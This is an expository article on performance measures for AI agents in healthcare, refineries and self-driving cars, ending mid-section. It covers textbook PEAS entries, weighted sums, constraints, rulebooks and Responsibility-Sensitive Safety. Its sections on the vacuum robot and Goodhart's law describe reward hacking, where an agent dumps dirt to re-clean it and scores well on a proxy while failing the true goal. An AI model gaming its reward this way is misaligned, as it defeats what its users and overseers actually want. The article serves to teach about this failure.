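# Performance measures for AI agents in healthcare, refineries and autonomous driving

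## What a performance measure is

A performance measure is the criterion people use to score the results of an agent's behaviour. In artificial intelligence, an *agent* is anything that perceives its surroundings through sensors and acts on them, such as a household thermostat, a program that recommends treatments, a controller that works the valves of an oil refinery, or a driverless taxi. The measure defines success for such a system, such as a healthy patient at reasonable cost, a pure product made safely and at high yield, or a safe, legal and comfortable trip. Each of these examples combines several goals that can conflict, so whoever turns them into numbers has to decide how much of one goal is worth giving up for another, and what to leave out.

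Much of the standard vocabulary comes from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. In *Intelligent Agents*, the second chapter of the first edition, Russell and Norvig (1995) treated the performance measure as a standard that outside observers set. They decided against asking the agent how well it had done because some agents could not answer and others would delude themselves. They also noted that the timing of the measurement matters, since a cleaning robot scored on its first hour gets credit for a fast start even if it idles for the rest of the day.

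An agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each situation. Russell and Norvig's textbook calls this the "agent function", which maps everything the agent has perceived so far to an action. A rational agent, in their sense, always picks the action with the highest expected score, given what it has perceived and what its designers built in. They imagine someone who crosses an empty street in Paris to greet a friend and is killed by a cargo door that has fallen off an airliner. Crossing was still a good choice, despite the outcome. Crossing a busy road without looking is a bad choice even if the person arrives unhurt, because looking first would have raised the expected score. A single outcome, such as one accident, is therefore weak evidence about a policy.

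### The textbook entries

Russell and Norvig advise a designer to begin by writing down the performance measure, the environment, the actuators (the parts that act) and the sensors, abbreviated as PEAS. The first edition of their textbook used PAGE, for percepts, actions, goals and environment, and a footnote explained that the "goals" were the measure by which people would judge the design. The chapter *Intelligent Agents* in the third edition (2010) has these entries for the three systems. The performance measures keep the book's wording, and the other columns condense it.

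| System | Performance measure | Environment | Actuators | Sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis system | Healthy patient, reduced costs | Patient, hospital and its staff | Screen showing questions, tests, treatments and referrals | Typed symptoms, findings and answers |
| Refinery controller | Purity, yield, safety | Refinery and its operators | Valves, pumps, heaters and displays | Thermometers, pressure gauges, chemical sensors |
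| Automated taxi | Safe, fast, legal, comfortable trip, maximize profits | Roads, traffic, pedestrians and customers | Steering, pedals, signal, horn and display | Cameras, sonar, GPS and vehicle instruments |

The wording has changed since 1995, when the diagnosis system was to "minimize costs" and the refinery controller was to "maximize purity, yield, safety". Taken literally, these goals would let a system minimise costs by spending nothing and a plant maximise safety by never starting up. The later, vaguer wording is therefore arguably more sensible.

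Between those two editions, the diagnosis entry probably had a third item, minimizing lawsuits. Weld and Fox's *Agents & Environments*, lecture slides for a University of Washington course from the years when the second edition (2003) was current, gives "Healthy patient, minimize costs, lawsuits". *Intelligent Agents*, slides from Hacettepe University in Ankara adapted from the textbook, has the same phrase. By 2010 the entry no longer included lawsuits. The item mattered because a hospital that wants few lawsuits has a reason to order tests that protect only the hospital, even though it will mostly do the same things as one that wants healthy patients.

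The taxi's entry in the book's summary stayed the same from 1995 to 2010. It left out several goals listed on the facing pages, which also include a remark that some of the goals obviously conflict. The missing goals were reaching the correct destination and limiting fuel use, wear and tear, and disturbance to other drivers. A later set of course slides, *Environments and Agent Archetecture*, adds "minimize impact on other road users" to the taxi's measure, probably following the fourth edition. Pedestrians had been in the environment column since 1995, as things the taxi would meet, but the measure covered them only through the word "safe".

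### The vacuum cleaner

The book illustrates a flawed measure with a robot vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares, A and B. A designer might propose measuring the amount of dirt it removes in an eight-hour shift. An agent that maximises this amount will clean up the dirt, dump it back on the floor and clean it up again. Slides from George Mason University, also titled *Intelligent Agents*, compare awarding one point for each square cleaned up with awarding one point for each clean square at each time step.

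To see how much they differ, suppose both squares start dirty, the agent starts on A, the run lasts 1,000 steps, and the agent can dump dirt as well as move, suck and wait.

| Policy | Score per square cleaned | Score per clean square at each step |
|---|---|---|
| Clean A, move, clean B, then wait | 2 | 1,998 |
| Clean A, dump the dirt, clean A again, and so on | 500 | 500 |

The dumping robot scores 250 times better than the one that does not dump on the first measure, but about four times worse on the second. Russell and Norvig draw the general rule that a performance measure should score the state of the world one wants, not the behaviour one expects from a good agent. The designer wants a clean floor, and sucking up dirt is only the expected way to get it. Giving a diagnosis system a point for every test it orders would repeat the mistake, because good doctors order tests but patients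 do not want them for their own sake.

Even when a measure scores results, its designer must decide what to count. The simplest cleaning policy in the book keeps moving between the two squares for the rest of the run after both are clean. It ties with the waiting robot at 1,998 points. If each move loses a point, as in the George Mason slides, its score falls to 1,000, while the waiting robot scores 1,997. The book also suggests penalties for electricity and noise, which presumably mattered to the robot's owner before the measure included them.

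An average can also hide differences in how agents behave. Two robots can produce the same average cleanliness, one by doing a mediocre job all day and the other by cleaning hard and taking long breaks. Russell and Norvig leave the choice between them to the reader as a philosophical question. The difference has practical consequences in a refinery, where a plant whose product meets the required purity on average may have shipped half its batches below it.

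### Objective, measure, reward and statistic

People use "the objective" for at least four different things, and a claim that a system "does well" could refer to any of them. The *true objective* is what the people concerned want, whether or not anyone has written it down. The *performance measure* is the criterion someone uses to score the results. The *reward function* gives a learning agent a number at each step, and the agent is trained to maximise the total. The *reported statistic* is the figure that a developer or regulator publishes afterwards. For example, a taxi firm might want trips that satisfy passengers and neighbours, and score its cars on safety, speed and fares. It might train the driving software on a number computed many times a second from speed and distance to other cars, and then publish collisions per million miles.

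The gap between the true objective and the performance measure is a long-standing concern. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Russell and Norvig (2021) cite the mathematician Norbert Wiener's warning that the purpose put into a machine had better be the one we really desire. In earlier editions, they assumed that designers supply the objective. In the fourth, they drop that assumption as a general principle and allow that a system may be uncertain about what people want and have to learn it while acting sensibly in the meantime. For most of the book, they still assume that someone can specify the measure correctly, which suggests that many of the field's methods depend on this assumption.

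A designer can deliberately give an agent a reward that differs from the performance measure. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, a 2010 paper on agents with limited powers of planning, distinguishes the designer's "objective reward function" from the reward that the agent receives. For a limited agent, the most useful reward often produces behaviour different from what the objective reward would lead to in the long run. For example, a taxi that plans only ten seconds ahead cannot use a reward for reaching a destination half an hour away, so the designer may reward it for each hundred metres of progress. This helps, but progress is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity used in place of the true objective, and the taxi can now earn reward for progress that no passenger would want. Other agents receive no reward at all. Russell and Norvig's example is the square-root routine in a calculator,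 which performs perfectly by an outside standard that appears nowhere in its code.

The statistic is also limited because it comes from a finite number of runs. The 2010 chapter recommends testing a simulated taxi in many combinations of traffic, lighting and weather and averaging the results, because a design that suits one scenario may fail in another. This is good advice, but it does little to detect rare events. If a policy causes a serious crash once in 10,000 trips, a test of 1,000 trips will show no such crash about nine times out of ten.

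### Expected total reward

The total reward of a run is the sum of the rewards at all its steps. Since the same policy can lead to many different runs, training aims at the expected value of that total, the average over all possible runs with each run weighted by its probability:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

In this formula, π is the policy, T is the number of steps, s<sub>t</sub> is the situation at step t, a<sub>t</sub> is the action the policy picks there, and r is the reward function. The sum inside the brackets is the total reward of one run, and 𝔼 is the average over possible runs. The Hacettepe version of *Intelligent Agents* applies the same idea to a single decision by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. If r is a poor measure of what people want, the formula is too, and a better search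 for the best π will exploit that flaw more thoroughly.

When a harm is rare, the policy that scores higher can depend on the penalty the designer sets for an event they may never have observed. Suppose that brisk driving earns one point more per trip than cautious driving but adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious crash. If the penalty for a crash is 5,000 points, the extra risk subtracts half a point per trip on average, and brisk driving scores higher. If the penalty is 20,000 points, the extra risk subtracts two points and cautious driving scores higher, though nearly every trip looks the same under either penalty.

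### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once the authorities use it for control. The best-known wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Both versions are called Goodhart's law.

As long as a robot vacuum cleaner only cleans, a full dust bag goes with a clean floor, so weighing the bag is a fair way to check the floor. That connection holds for the behaviour people have seen so far, but an agent that maximises the bag's weight chooses from everything it can do, including behaviour that makes the bag heavier without cleaning the floor. This is usually called *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on a proxy through behaviour that does badly on the true objective. *Defining and Characterizing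 Reward Gaming*, a 2022 paper, calls a proxy "unhackable" if raising its expected total can never lower the expected total of the true reward, a condition that is very hard to meet.

Strathern's wording is too strong if read as a theorem. If the robot cannot dump dirt, the count of squares cleaned becomes harmless, because the maximum score is two and a policy can reach it only by cleaning both squares. The count still does not reward speed. How badly a proxy fails therefore depends on the actuators as well as on the proxy, and a measure that worked well for a system that could only advise may need to be reassessed once the system can act.

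People use proxies because they are easier to measure. Russell and Norvig pointed out in 1995 that finding out how clean a floor is takes more trouble than weighing the dirt.

### What the three settings have in common

The first edition's table of environments gives medical diagnosis, refinery control and taxi driving identical ratings, all at the difficult end. In all three, the agent cannot perceive everything relevant, outcomes are uncertain, present decisions affect later ones, and the world keeps changing while the agent deliberates. These features also make it hard to write a good performance measure for any of them.

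Each performance measure includes several attributes, which come in different units. For a refinery, purity is a percentage, yield is a volume, and safety might be a number of injuries. A taxi trip can be measured in minutes, fares, traffic violations and jolts. The textbook entries list these attributes without a rule for trading one off against another, so designers need a way to weigh or rank them.

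The most serious harms are also rare. A missed diagnosis, a refinery fire or a high-speed collision can kill, but the great majority of working days pass without one. Ordinary records are therefore a poor guide to how well an agent avoids these harms, which is the part of the measure that matters most.

Many results also arrive late. A treatment may take years to show its benefit or harm, corrosion can weaken a pipe long before it leaks, and wear on a car shows up in next year's repair bill. Anyone who needs a score this week has to use an earlier sign as a proxy for the outcome, even if they don't think of it as a proxy.

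Lastly, each system affects people who did not choose it, such as the cyclist beside a taxi or a patient who may arrive at the hospital unconscious. The refinery's entry mentions operators but not the people who live downwind. Russell and Norvig (2021 edition) say the performance measure is, at least initially, in the mind of the machine's designer or its intended users, and this group does not include the cyclist or the refinery's neighbours.

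## Ways of combining several criteria

An agent choosing a single action needs a rule for trading one attribute off against another, and so does anyone comparing two policies. For driving, *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi et al., 2021) lists progress, travel time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear, the passenger's experience and effects on people outside the car. A designer has to quantify each of these and combine the numbers into one. The right way to do this may differ between regions, and even between contexts for the same car, because the people with a stake in the trip differ.

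Designers mostly use one of five methods: a weighted sum, conversion to a single unit such as money, a hard constraint, a priority ordering, or a shortlist from which people choose. These methods can lead to different choices, as in an invented example of a refinery that can run at setting A or setting B. In this example, a "serious release" is an escape of toxic or flammable material.

| | Setting A | Setting B |
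|---|---|---|
| Income per day | $100,000 | $104,000 |
| Income per year | $36.5 million | $37.96 million |
| Serious releases | One per 10,000 years | One per 1,000 years |
| Expected releases per year | 0.0001 | 0.001 |

B earns $1.46 million more a year and adds 0.0009 expected releases.

### Weighted sums

A weighted sum multiplies each attribute's score by a weight and adds up the results:

$$U(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i\,z_i(x)$$

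Here x is an option, z<sub>i</sub>(x) is its score on attribute i, w<sub>i</sub> is the weight of that attribute and m is the number of attributes. The agent takes the option with the highest total. In the refinery, suppose that each dollar of income adds one point and each expected release subtracts w points. B earns $1.46 million more than A but adds 0.0009 expected releases, so B has the higher total as long as 0.0009 × w is less than 1.46 million. The agent therefore chooses B if avoiding a release is worth less than about $1.62 billion, and A if it is worth more.

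*Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization* (Frommann, 2026) calls this method "fully compensatory" because enough improvement in one attribute can make up for any loss in another. The method also assumes a constant exchange rate between attributes. If a release is valued at $1 billion, a third setting that caused a release every ten years would score higher than A if it brought in about $100 million more a year. Many people who would accept B on those terms would refuse the third setting, although the price per release is the same.

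Weights are also hard to interpret. Frommann points out that their effect depends on the scale of each attribute and on which options are available. For example, a weight of 0.5 on purity has a different effect if the purity score runs from 0 to 100% than if it runs from 99 to 100%. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a designer who wants a power system to double its output, where doubling the weight on output may not achieve this.

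Designers often tune the weights on the criteria by trial and error until the behaviour looks acceptable. Hayes and colleagues call this "semi-blind", because the designer sees only the policies that a few sets of weights produce and may miss a much better one. They cite two studies of a wet clutch, which has to engage quickly and smoothly. The earlier study trained a controller on a single reward and got acceptable results. The later one tried several ways of combining speed and smoothness, and some of the resulting policies were better than the earlier study's.

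A single total also makes mistakes harder to diagnose. If a household robot breaks a vase, its designers may learn only that swerving would have scored 3.451 points lower. With separate scores, they might learn that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the dog by half a percentage point. They could then ask whether the robot had overestimated that chance or they had given too much weight to avoiding the dog.

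### Money as the common unit

Conversion to money has the same mathematical form, with prices as the weights:

$$V(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{m} p_i\,q_i(x)$$

In this formula, q<sub>i</sub>(x) is the amount of good or harm i that option x produces, and p<sub>i</sub> is its price per unit, negative for a harm. Prices have an advantage over arbitrary weights because they can come from outside the design team, so other people can check them. Hayes and colleagues consider a linear formula natural when every attribute is traded on an open market. Knox and colleagues propose a financial currency as the unit for driving rewards, although much of what matters on a road has no market price.

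In a refinery, crude oil, petrol and fuel gas have market prices, but a toxic release does not, so an analyst has to estimate its cost from the harm it would cause. Official and academic measures for deaths and illness include the value of a statistical life and the quality-adjusted life year. Suppose a release would kill ten people on average, each death is valued at $10 million, and the other damage comes to $500 million. The total is $600 million, well below the $1.62 billion at which the choice switches, so this method selects B.

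The result depends on whose losses the analyst counts. Suppose instead that the release would do $5 billion of damage to the surrounding town, but the company could pay at most $500 million before going bankrupt. B's extra risk then costs the company an average of $450,000 a year, which its extra income easily covers. The company and the town together lose an average of $4.5 million a year, about three times what B gains. Both calculations are correct, but the first leaves out the damage the company couldn't pay for. Adding up expected dollars also treats a $5 billion disaster once in 1,000 years as equal to a $5 million loss every year, which the town's residents might reasonably dispute.

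### Hard constraints

Instead of pricing a harm, a designer can cap it and maximise something else. The standard version for learning agents is the *constrained Markov decision process*, which *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) sets out. A Markov decision process is a model in which the next situation depends only on the present one and the action taken. The constrained version adds one or more costs, each with its own limit:

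$$\max_{\pi}\; J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_{c}(\pi)\le d$$

J(π) is the expected total reward of policy π, J<sub>c</sub>(π) is its expected total cost, and d is the limit on that cost. If a regulator allows the refinery one serious release per 5,000 years, d is 0.0002 releases a year. B's rate of 0.001 is five times the limit, so the plant must run at A, however much B would earn.

A limit on an average can allow settings that it appears to forbid. The refinery could run at B one day in nine, or about 40 days a year, and at A the rest of the time. It would then average exactly one release per 5,000 years and earn another $162,000 a year. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) describes the same feature in a controller that incurs a penalty whenever the process enters a dangerously hot zone. The constraint keeps the average penalty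 over many runs below the limit, but does not prohibit any single entry.

Suppose the limit is an average of one minute per run in the hot zone. One controller spends exactly one minute there in every run. Another stays out of it in 99 runs out of 100 and spends 100 minutes there in the remaining one, perhaps long enough to rupture the vessel. Both meet the limit. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) gives this kind of case as the reason for *chance constraints*, which limit the probability of a bad run:

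$$\Pr\left(\sum_{t=1}^{T} c(s_t,a_t) > k\right)\le \delta$$

The sum covers one run, k is its largest allowed value, and δ is the largest acceptable probability of exceeding k. With k at ten minutes and δ at 1 in 1,000, the steady controller passes and the erratic one fails. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) adds a stricter form that requires the process to stay within its limits at every moment, which neither controller achieves. "The agent respects a safety constraint" can therefore mean at least three things, and the weakest is common in research on learning agents.

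Under any form of hard constraint, a tiny difference can decide whether a setting is allowed. A setting with one release per 5,001 years passes, one with a release per 4,999 years fails, and the plant gets no credit for doing better than the limit. The limit also implies a price for a release, even if nobody states it. If the regulator relaxed the limit slightly, the refinery could run at B a little more often and would gain $1.62 billion in income per additional expected release, the same figure at which the weighted sum switches. Nobody can check compliance by counting releases, since no refinery has run for 5,000 years. The frequencies have to come from engineering estimates, which may be wrong by more than the gap between a pass and a fail.

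### Priority orderings

A priority ordering ranks the criteria and uses a lower one only to break ties on all the higher ones. Mathematicians call it *lexicographic*, because dictionaries order words in the same way, letter by letter. Option x beats option y when there is some criterion k for which

$$z_j(x)=z_j(y)\ \text{ for all } j<k,\quad\text{and}\quad z_k(x)>z_k(y).$$

If safety is ranked first and income second, the refinery runs at A. It would still run at A if B's risk were one release per 9,999 years instead of one per 1,000. The plant would then give up $1.46 million a year to avoid about 0.00000001 expected releases a year, a difference too small for any engineer to estimate. That choice implies a value of roughly $146 trillion per release avoided.

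A lexicographic ordering ranks options by the most important criterion and uses the lower criteria only to break ties. Putting safety above income in such an ordering assumes that no amount of income is worth any amount of safety. When the top criterion is a continuous quantity such as a probability, two options almost never tie, so the lower criteria almost never count. An ordering that puts safety above income, comfort and speed can in practice be a ranking by safety alone. The method works better when the top criterion has only a few possible values, such as whether a batch is legal to sell, because many options will then tie.

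A common fix is to allow some *slack*. Hayes and colleagues describe methods that give up a set amount on the first objective to gain on the others. If the refinery allows a slack of 0.0001 releases a year above the safest available setting, it can choose the most profitable setting with a risk of up to 0.0002, which is the same one-in-5,000-years limit as before. The slack makes the ordering usable, but someone has to choose its size, and the strict ordering was supposed to avoid this kind of trade-off.

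### Leaving the choice to people

Sometimes a computer can narrow the field without any weights at all. An option is *undominated* if no other option is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one. The set of such options is the *Pareto front*, after the economist Vilfredo Pareto:

$$P=\{x:\ \text{no } y \text{ has } z_i(y)\ge z_i(x) \text{ for all } i \text{ and } z_j(y)>z_j(x) \text{ for some } j\}$$

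Suppose the refinery also has a setting C that earns $99,000 a day with one release per 5,000 years. A earns more and has fewer releases, so nobody who wants both should choose C. A and B remain, and a person has to choose between them.

*Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026) sets out that, with positive weights, the winner is always undominated. But some undominated options may never win, so a designer who tries every possible set of weights may not find the whole list. For example, a taxi might have three routes, scored for speed and comfort: fast (10, 0), gentle (0, 10) and balanced (4, 4). If speed has weight w and comfort 1 − w, the totals are 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. One of the first two totals is always at least 5, so the balanced route never wins, although neither of the others beats it on both attributes. *ParetoChat* (2026) calls such options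 "unsupported".

Frommann tested this on two curves of possible designs, using 99 different weights and 10,001 points on each curve. On the curve that bulged away from the ideal, the weighted sum picked only the two extremes. Other formulas picked designs in between, including one that minimizes the largest shortfall of any attribute from its ideal value. If the ideal taxi route scores (10, 10), the fast and gentle routes each have a worst shortfall of 10 and the balanced route has a worst shortfall of 6, so this formula picks the balanced route. Changing the weights in a sum can't select a balanced design on such a curve, so a designer who wants one has to use a formula that rewards balance.

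Another way round the problem is to choose at random. A taxi firm that tosses a coin between the fast and gentle routes averages (5, 5), which beats the balanced route on both attributes. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) relies on the general result that the set of average scores an agent can reach has no gaps of this kind once it may randomise, though weights can still miss options when the choice has to be deterministic. But each passenger still gets a route that scores zero on one attribute. Hayes and colleagues remark that patients would probably object if a system picked their medicines at random, and that nobody should accept a reservoir policy with some chance of draining the water onto the town below.

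Whether an average is acceptable depends on who bears the individual results. Suppose a trip is only as good as its worse attribute. If the firm averages the trips first, the coin toss gives (5, 5), which is worth 5, more than the balanced route's 4. If it values each trip first and then averages, the coin toss is worth 0. Hayes and colleagues compare a commuter whose employer cares only about how punctual they usually are with one who pays a fine for each late arrival. A patient who gets one chance at a treatment is like the second commuter. The order of the two steps makes no difference with a weighted sum, which is perhaps why designers can easily overlook the order.

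The main argument for a shortlist is that it leaves the decision with the people who ought to make it. An engineer who sets the weights for a reservoir is guessing what a government wants and how the weights will affect the water level. With a shortlist, a local council could compare floods, irrigation and electricity directly. Reviewers may also notice that a criterion is missing. In one of Hayes and colleagues' examples, a traffic system treats pollution as a single attribute until someone sees on a map that levels are high around a school. The solution is to score pollution near schools separately.

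Discarding the options that are worse than another on every criterion and letting a person choose from the rest only works if that person has the time and authority to choose, and if the list is short enough to read. With many criteria, most options beat each of the others on at least one, so few are discarded. Software can help people explore a long list, and *ParetoChat* offers an interface based on a language model. A refinery manager can spend a morning on the choice, and a patient can discuss it with a doctor. A self-driving taxi has a fraction of a second to react when a child runs into the road, so people have to set its priorities beforehand.

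### How a refinery divides the work

Refineries usually combine several of these methods by assigning them to separate systems. Every few hours, or once a day, an economic optimiser uses the prices of crude oil, energy and products to calculate the most profitable operating targets. A lower-level controller adjusts flows and temperatures every minute or so to follow those targets while keeping product purity and equipment within set limits. An independent shutdown system, with its own sensors and valves, stops the process if a pressure or temperature reaches a dangerous level, regardless of the cost of lost production.

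Purity belongs among the limits because customers usually pay no more for a product that exceeds the specification than for one that meets it. The excess quality is called *product giveaway*. Removing more impurities takes energy and sends some of the valuable product into a cheaper stream, which reduces yield. The textbook's 1995 goal of maximising purity would therefore reward product giveaway.

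Some giveaway is deliberate, since purity varies and a batch below specification may be unsaleable. Suppose a product must be 95% pure and its purity varies with a standard deviation of half a percentage point. If the plant aims for 96%, purity will fall below 95% about 2% of the time. A controller that halves the variation lets the plant aim for 95.5% with the same failure rate. If each extra point of purity reduces a daily output of 20,000 barrels by 1%, the lower target yields 100 more barrels a day. Better control raises the yield without changing how much purity is worth relative to yield.

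Dividing the work between separate systems does not remove the trade-off between profit and safety. Suppose setting A causes a dangerous rise in pressure once in 100 years, setting B earns more but causes one every ten years, and the shutdown system fails one time in 100. There would then be one release per 10,000 years at A and one per 1,000 years at B. An optimiser that maximises only income will choose B, and the shutdown system, although it can override the optimiser, will have to act ten times as often. Readers of a report on a plant trial of an AI controller should therefore check which of these systems the controller replaced and whether its performance measure included how often the shutdown system had to act.

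### Rulebooks for driving

A priority ordering for cars needs more detail than "safety first". *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes one that nuTonomy used on its self-driving cars. Each rule in a *rulebook* is a function that gives every possible outcome a violation score, with zero for full compliance. The speed-limit rule could count the seconds spent above 45 km/h instead of recording only whether the car broke the limit. A car that has to speed for a more important reason will then do so for as short a time as possible. The rule against hitting people could measure the kinetic energy transferred to their bodies, so that a car that cannot avoid a collision still brakes as hard as it can.

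A rulebook ranks its rules by priority, and the ranking may be incomplete. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, there is a higher-ranking rule that x violates less. If the ranking is complete, this is the lexicographic ordering. An incomplete ranking leaves some outcomes unranked, so developers can decide the details later. They can also merge rules of equal rank into a weighted sum, so that violating one of them less can compensate for violating another more, while higher-ranking rules still take priority.

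Small changes in the ranking can change what the car does. In one experiment, a parked vehicle blocks part of the lane. If keeping a safe distance from obstacles ranks above staying in the lane, the car crosses the line to pass with more room. With the opposite ranking, it stays in the lane and passes closer to the parked vehicle. In another experiment, the car is travelling at 9.5 metres per second when two vehicles suddenly appear about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, both moving slowly towards it. It cannot stop in time. If the rulebook treats all collisions alike, the car swerves into the opposite lane, where it has more distance to brake and will hit at a lower speed. If avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault ranks above avoiding those caused by others, the car stays in its lane, even though the impact is harder.

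As that result shows, a car that ranks blame strictly above harm can choose the more severe crash, though a passenger might well prefer the gentler one, whoever would be liable. Censi and colleagues say that rules on safety and liability, including priorities of this kind, should come from national or global regulation after public debate, rather than from engineers. They regard only human safety at the top as settled. Comfort and progress are at the bottom of their illustrative ranking for a taxi. The company's cars used about 15 rules, and they estimate that covering all the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals.

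Important rules are hard to add in this format because a new rule can reverse existing rankings unless it goes at the bottom. If developers discover late that they have forgotten cyclists' comfort, for example, the technically safe option is to put it below everything else, even though it may belong higher.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Mobileye's Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of hard constraints on driving. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) designed it, in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, so that engineers could verify the constraints without waiting for accident statistics. They estimate that human driving leads to about one fatal accident per million hours, and suggest that the public would want machines to be 1,000 times safer. Testing on the road whether a car is that safe would take about 30 billion miles, and engineers would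 have to repeat the test after a change to the planning software.

RSS is an interpretation of the *duty of care*, the legal principle that people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. It puts five common-sense rules into mathematical form:

- Do not hit someone from behind.
- Do not cut in recklessly.
- Do not take the right of way when others fail to give it.
- Be careful where visibility is limited.
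- Avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

For the rule against hitting someone from behind, the model calculates a minimum safe distance between two cars travelling in the same direction:

$$d_{\min}=\left[v_r\rho+\frac{1}{2}a\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+\rho a)^2}{2b_{\min}}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\right]_+$$

The rear car's speed is v<sub>r</sub>, the front car's is v<sub>f</sub>, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes the worst case within stated limits. The front car brakes at up to b<sub>max</sub>, while the rear car accelerates at a rate of up to <i>a</i> until it responds, and then brakes at b<sub>min</sub> or more. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance. The plus sign means a negative result counts as zero.

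The distance depends heavily on the assumed braking rates. The distances below are for two cars travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with a response time of half a second and a maximum acceleration of 2 m/s². The values are illustrative.

| Assumed braking | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| Front car at most 8 m/s², rear car at least 4 m/s² | 40 m |
| Front car at most 8 m/s², rear car at least 6 m/s² | 22 m |
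| Front car can stop instantly, rear car at least 4 m/s² | 65 m |

When the gap falls below the safe distance, the rear car must make a "proper response". It may accelerate at no more than *a* during the response time, and must then brake at *b*<sub>min</sub> or more until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car which always does this will never hit the car in front, as long as that car keeps to the assumptions. The gap must become unsafe before any collision, and a proper response begun at that moment is enough to prevent contact. With several cars nearby, the planner calculates the acceleration limit each one imposes and applies the strictest. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to confirm the model's safety for movement along the road.

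The proof covers only cars that behave as the formula assumes. If the front car brakes harder than b<sub>max</sub>, the rear car can hit it while following every rule. The guarantee also covers only planning, so it does not help if the sensors miss the front car.

### Safety first and the parked car

If safety has strict priority and every trip carries some risk, the best policy seems to be never to drive. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues raise this objection themselves, using the example of a car surrounded by other cars on a busy motorway. It cannot guarantee that none of them will hit it, and a rule against being in that position would amount to "staying in the parking lot". *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) also states that avoiding every situation in which others could cause a crash is neither possible nor sensible.

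RSS changes which requirement has priority. The car must not cause an accident, given reasonable assumptions about other drivers, but it may enter situations in which someone else could cause one. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes this as an obligation not to drive aggressively, combined with permission to drive assertively. Assertive driving matters because an overly defensive car would confuse human drivers and block the road. *Vision Zero* (2019), a paper on RSS, makes agile driving one of the model's explicit goals.

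Rulebooks can avoid this problem differently. Any trajectory without a predicted collision gets a violation score of zero on the collision rule, so many trajectories tie and lower-priority rules can favour those that move the car towards its destination. If the developer instead scores the probability of a collision, the ties disappear and staying parked ranks best again. The rulebooks of Censi and colleagues also have no category of forbidden outcomes, so a car that cannot avoid breaking a rule still has a least bad option.

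Another approach is to determine which actions are safe first, then train the agent to make progress. *Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (Gu, 2024) uses a program that searches every state of a simplified traffic model for actions that never lead to a collision or take the car off the road. These actions form a *safety shield*, and the learning agent may choose only among them. The shield still lets a car that needs to turn left wait almost until time runs out, so the agent also needs a reward for reaching its destination. Search time grows exponentially with the length of the trip, which limits the method to short manoeuvres for now.

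Gu recommends *reward automata* for tasks with several objectives. A reward automaton is a small state machine that tracks which stage a task has reached and gives rewards based on that stage. A taxi might earn a reward for reaching the passenger, and only then for approaching the destination. Gu reports that reward automata greatly improve learning, especially with several objectives. They help when the objectives come in sequence, but within each stage the designer still has to decide how much comfort to give up to save a minute.

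These replies let the car move, but each depends on a number that someone must choose, such as the assumed braking of the car in front or the threshold at which the planner predicts a collision. In RSS, the assumed braking is b<sub>max</sub>, and a higher value covers more emergencies but slows traffic. If b<sub>max</sub> is infinite, the car must treat every vehicle ahead as stationary, which gives the 65 metres in the table and does not allow a normal flow of traffic. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values, with adjustments for rain, ice and snow. A regulator who chooses 8 m/s² accepts that a car will sometimes hit one that brakes harder, in order to shorten the gap from 65 metres to 40.

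## What theory says about omitted values

Weighted sums, prices, hard constraints and priority orderings all apply only to attributes that someone has listed. An *omitted attribute* is something people value that the list leaves out. For example, a refinery's performance measure might cover purity and yield but not wear on the pumps. The omission does no harm if the agent's actions don't affect pump wear, but it matters once the agent can raise the yield by running the pumps harder.

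Economists had already studied this problem in workers' pay. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom considered a worker who divides effort among several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. A bonus for the measurable tasks can draw effort away from the rest. For example, if a school pays teachers by test results, they may spend less time on curiosity and creative thinking. Holmström and Milgrom showed that a fixed wage can be better than a bonus, even when the employer can measure part of the job well, provided the worker will do some useful work without a bonus. A fixed reward does not work for a learning agent. If every policy earns the same reward, the agent cannot learn to favour one over another, so its designer has to score something.

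### A model of an incomplete measure

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes a similar problem for AI agents. In its model, the world has L attributes, s<sub>1</sub> to s<sub>L</sub>, and a person wants more of each. The person's utility, U(s), is the value they place on the whole state of the world. Resources are limited, so only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are possible. C rises with every attribute because having more of any attribute uses resources. Each attribute i also has a minimum value, b<sub>i</sub>.

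The agent's measure includes fewer than L attributes and rises when any included attribute increases. The agent keeps changing the world, moving only through possible states, until its score approaches the highest value it can reach. The model doesn't specify how the agent does this, so the results apply to any algorithm that brings the score close to that value.

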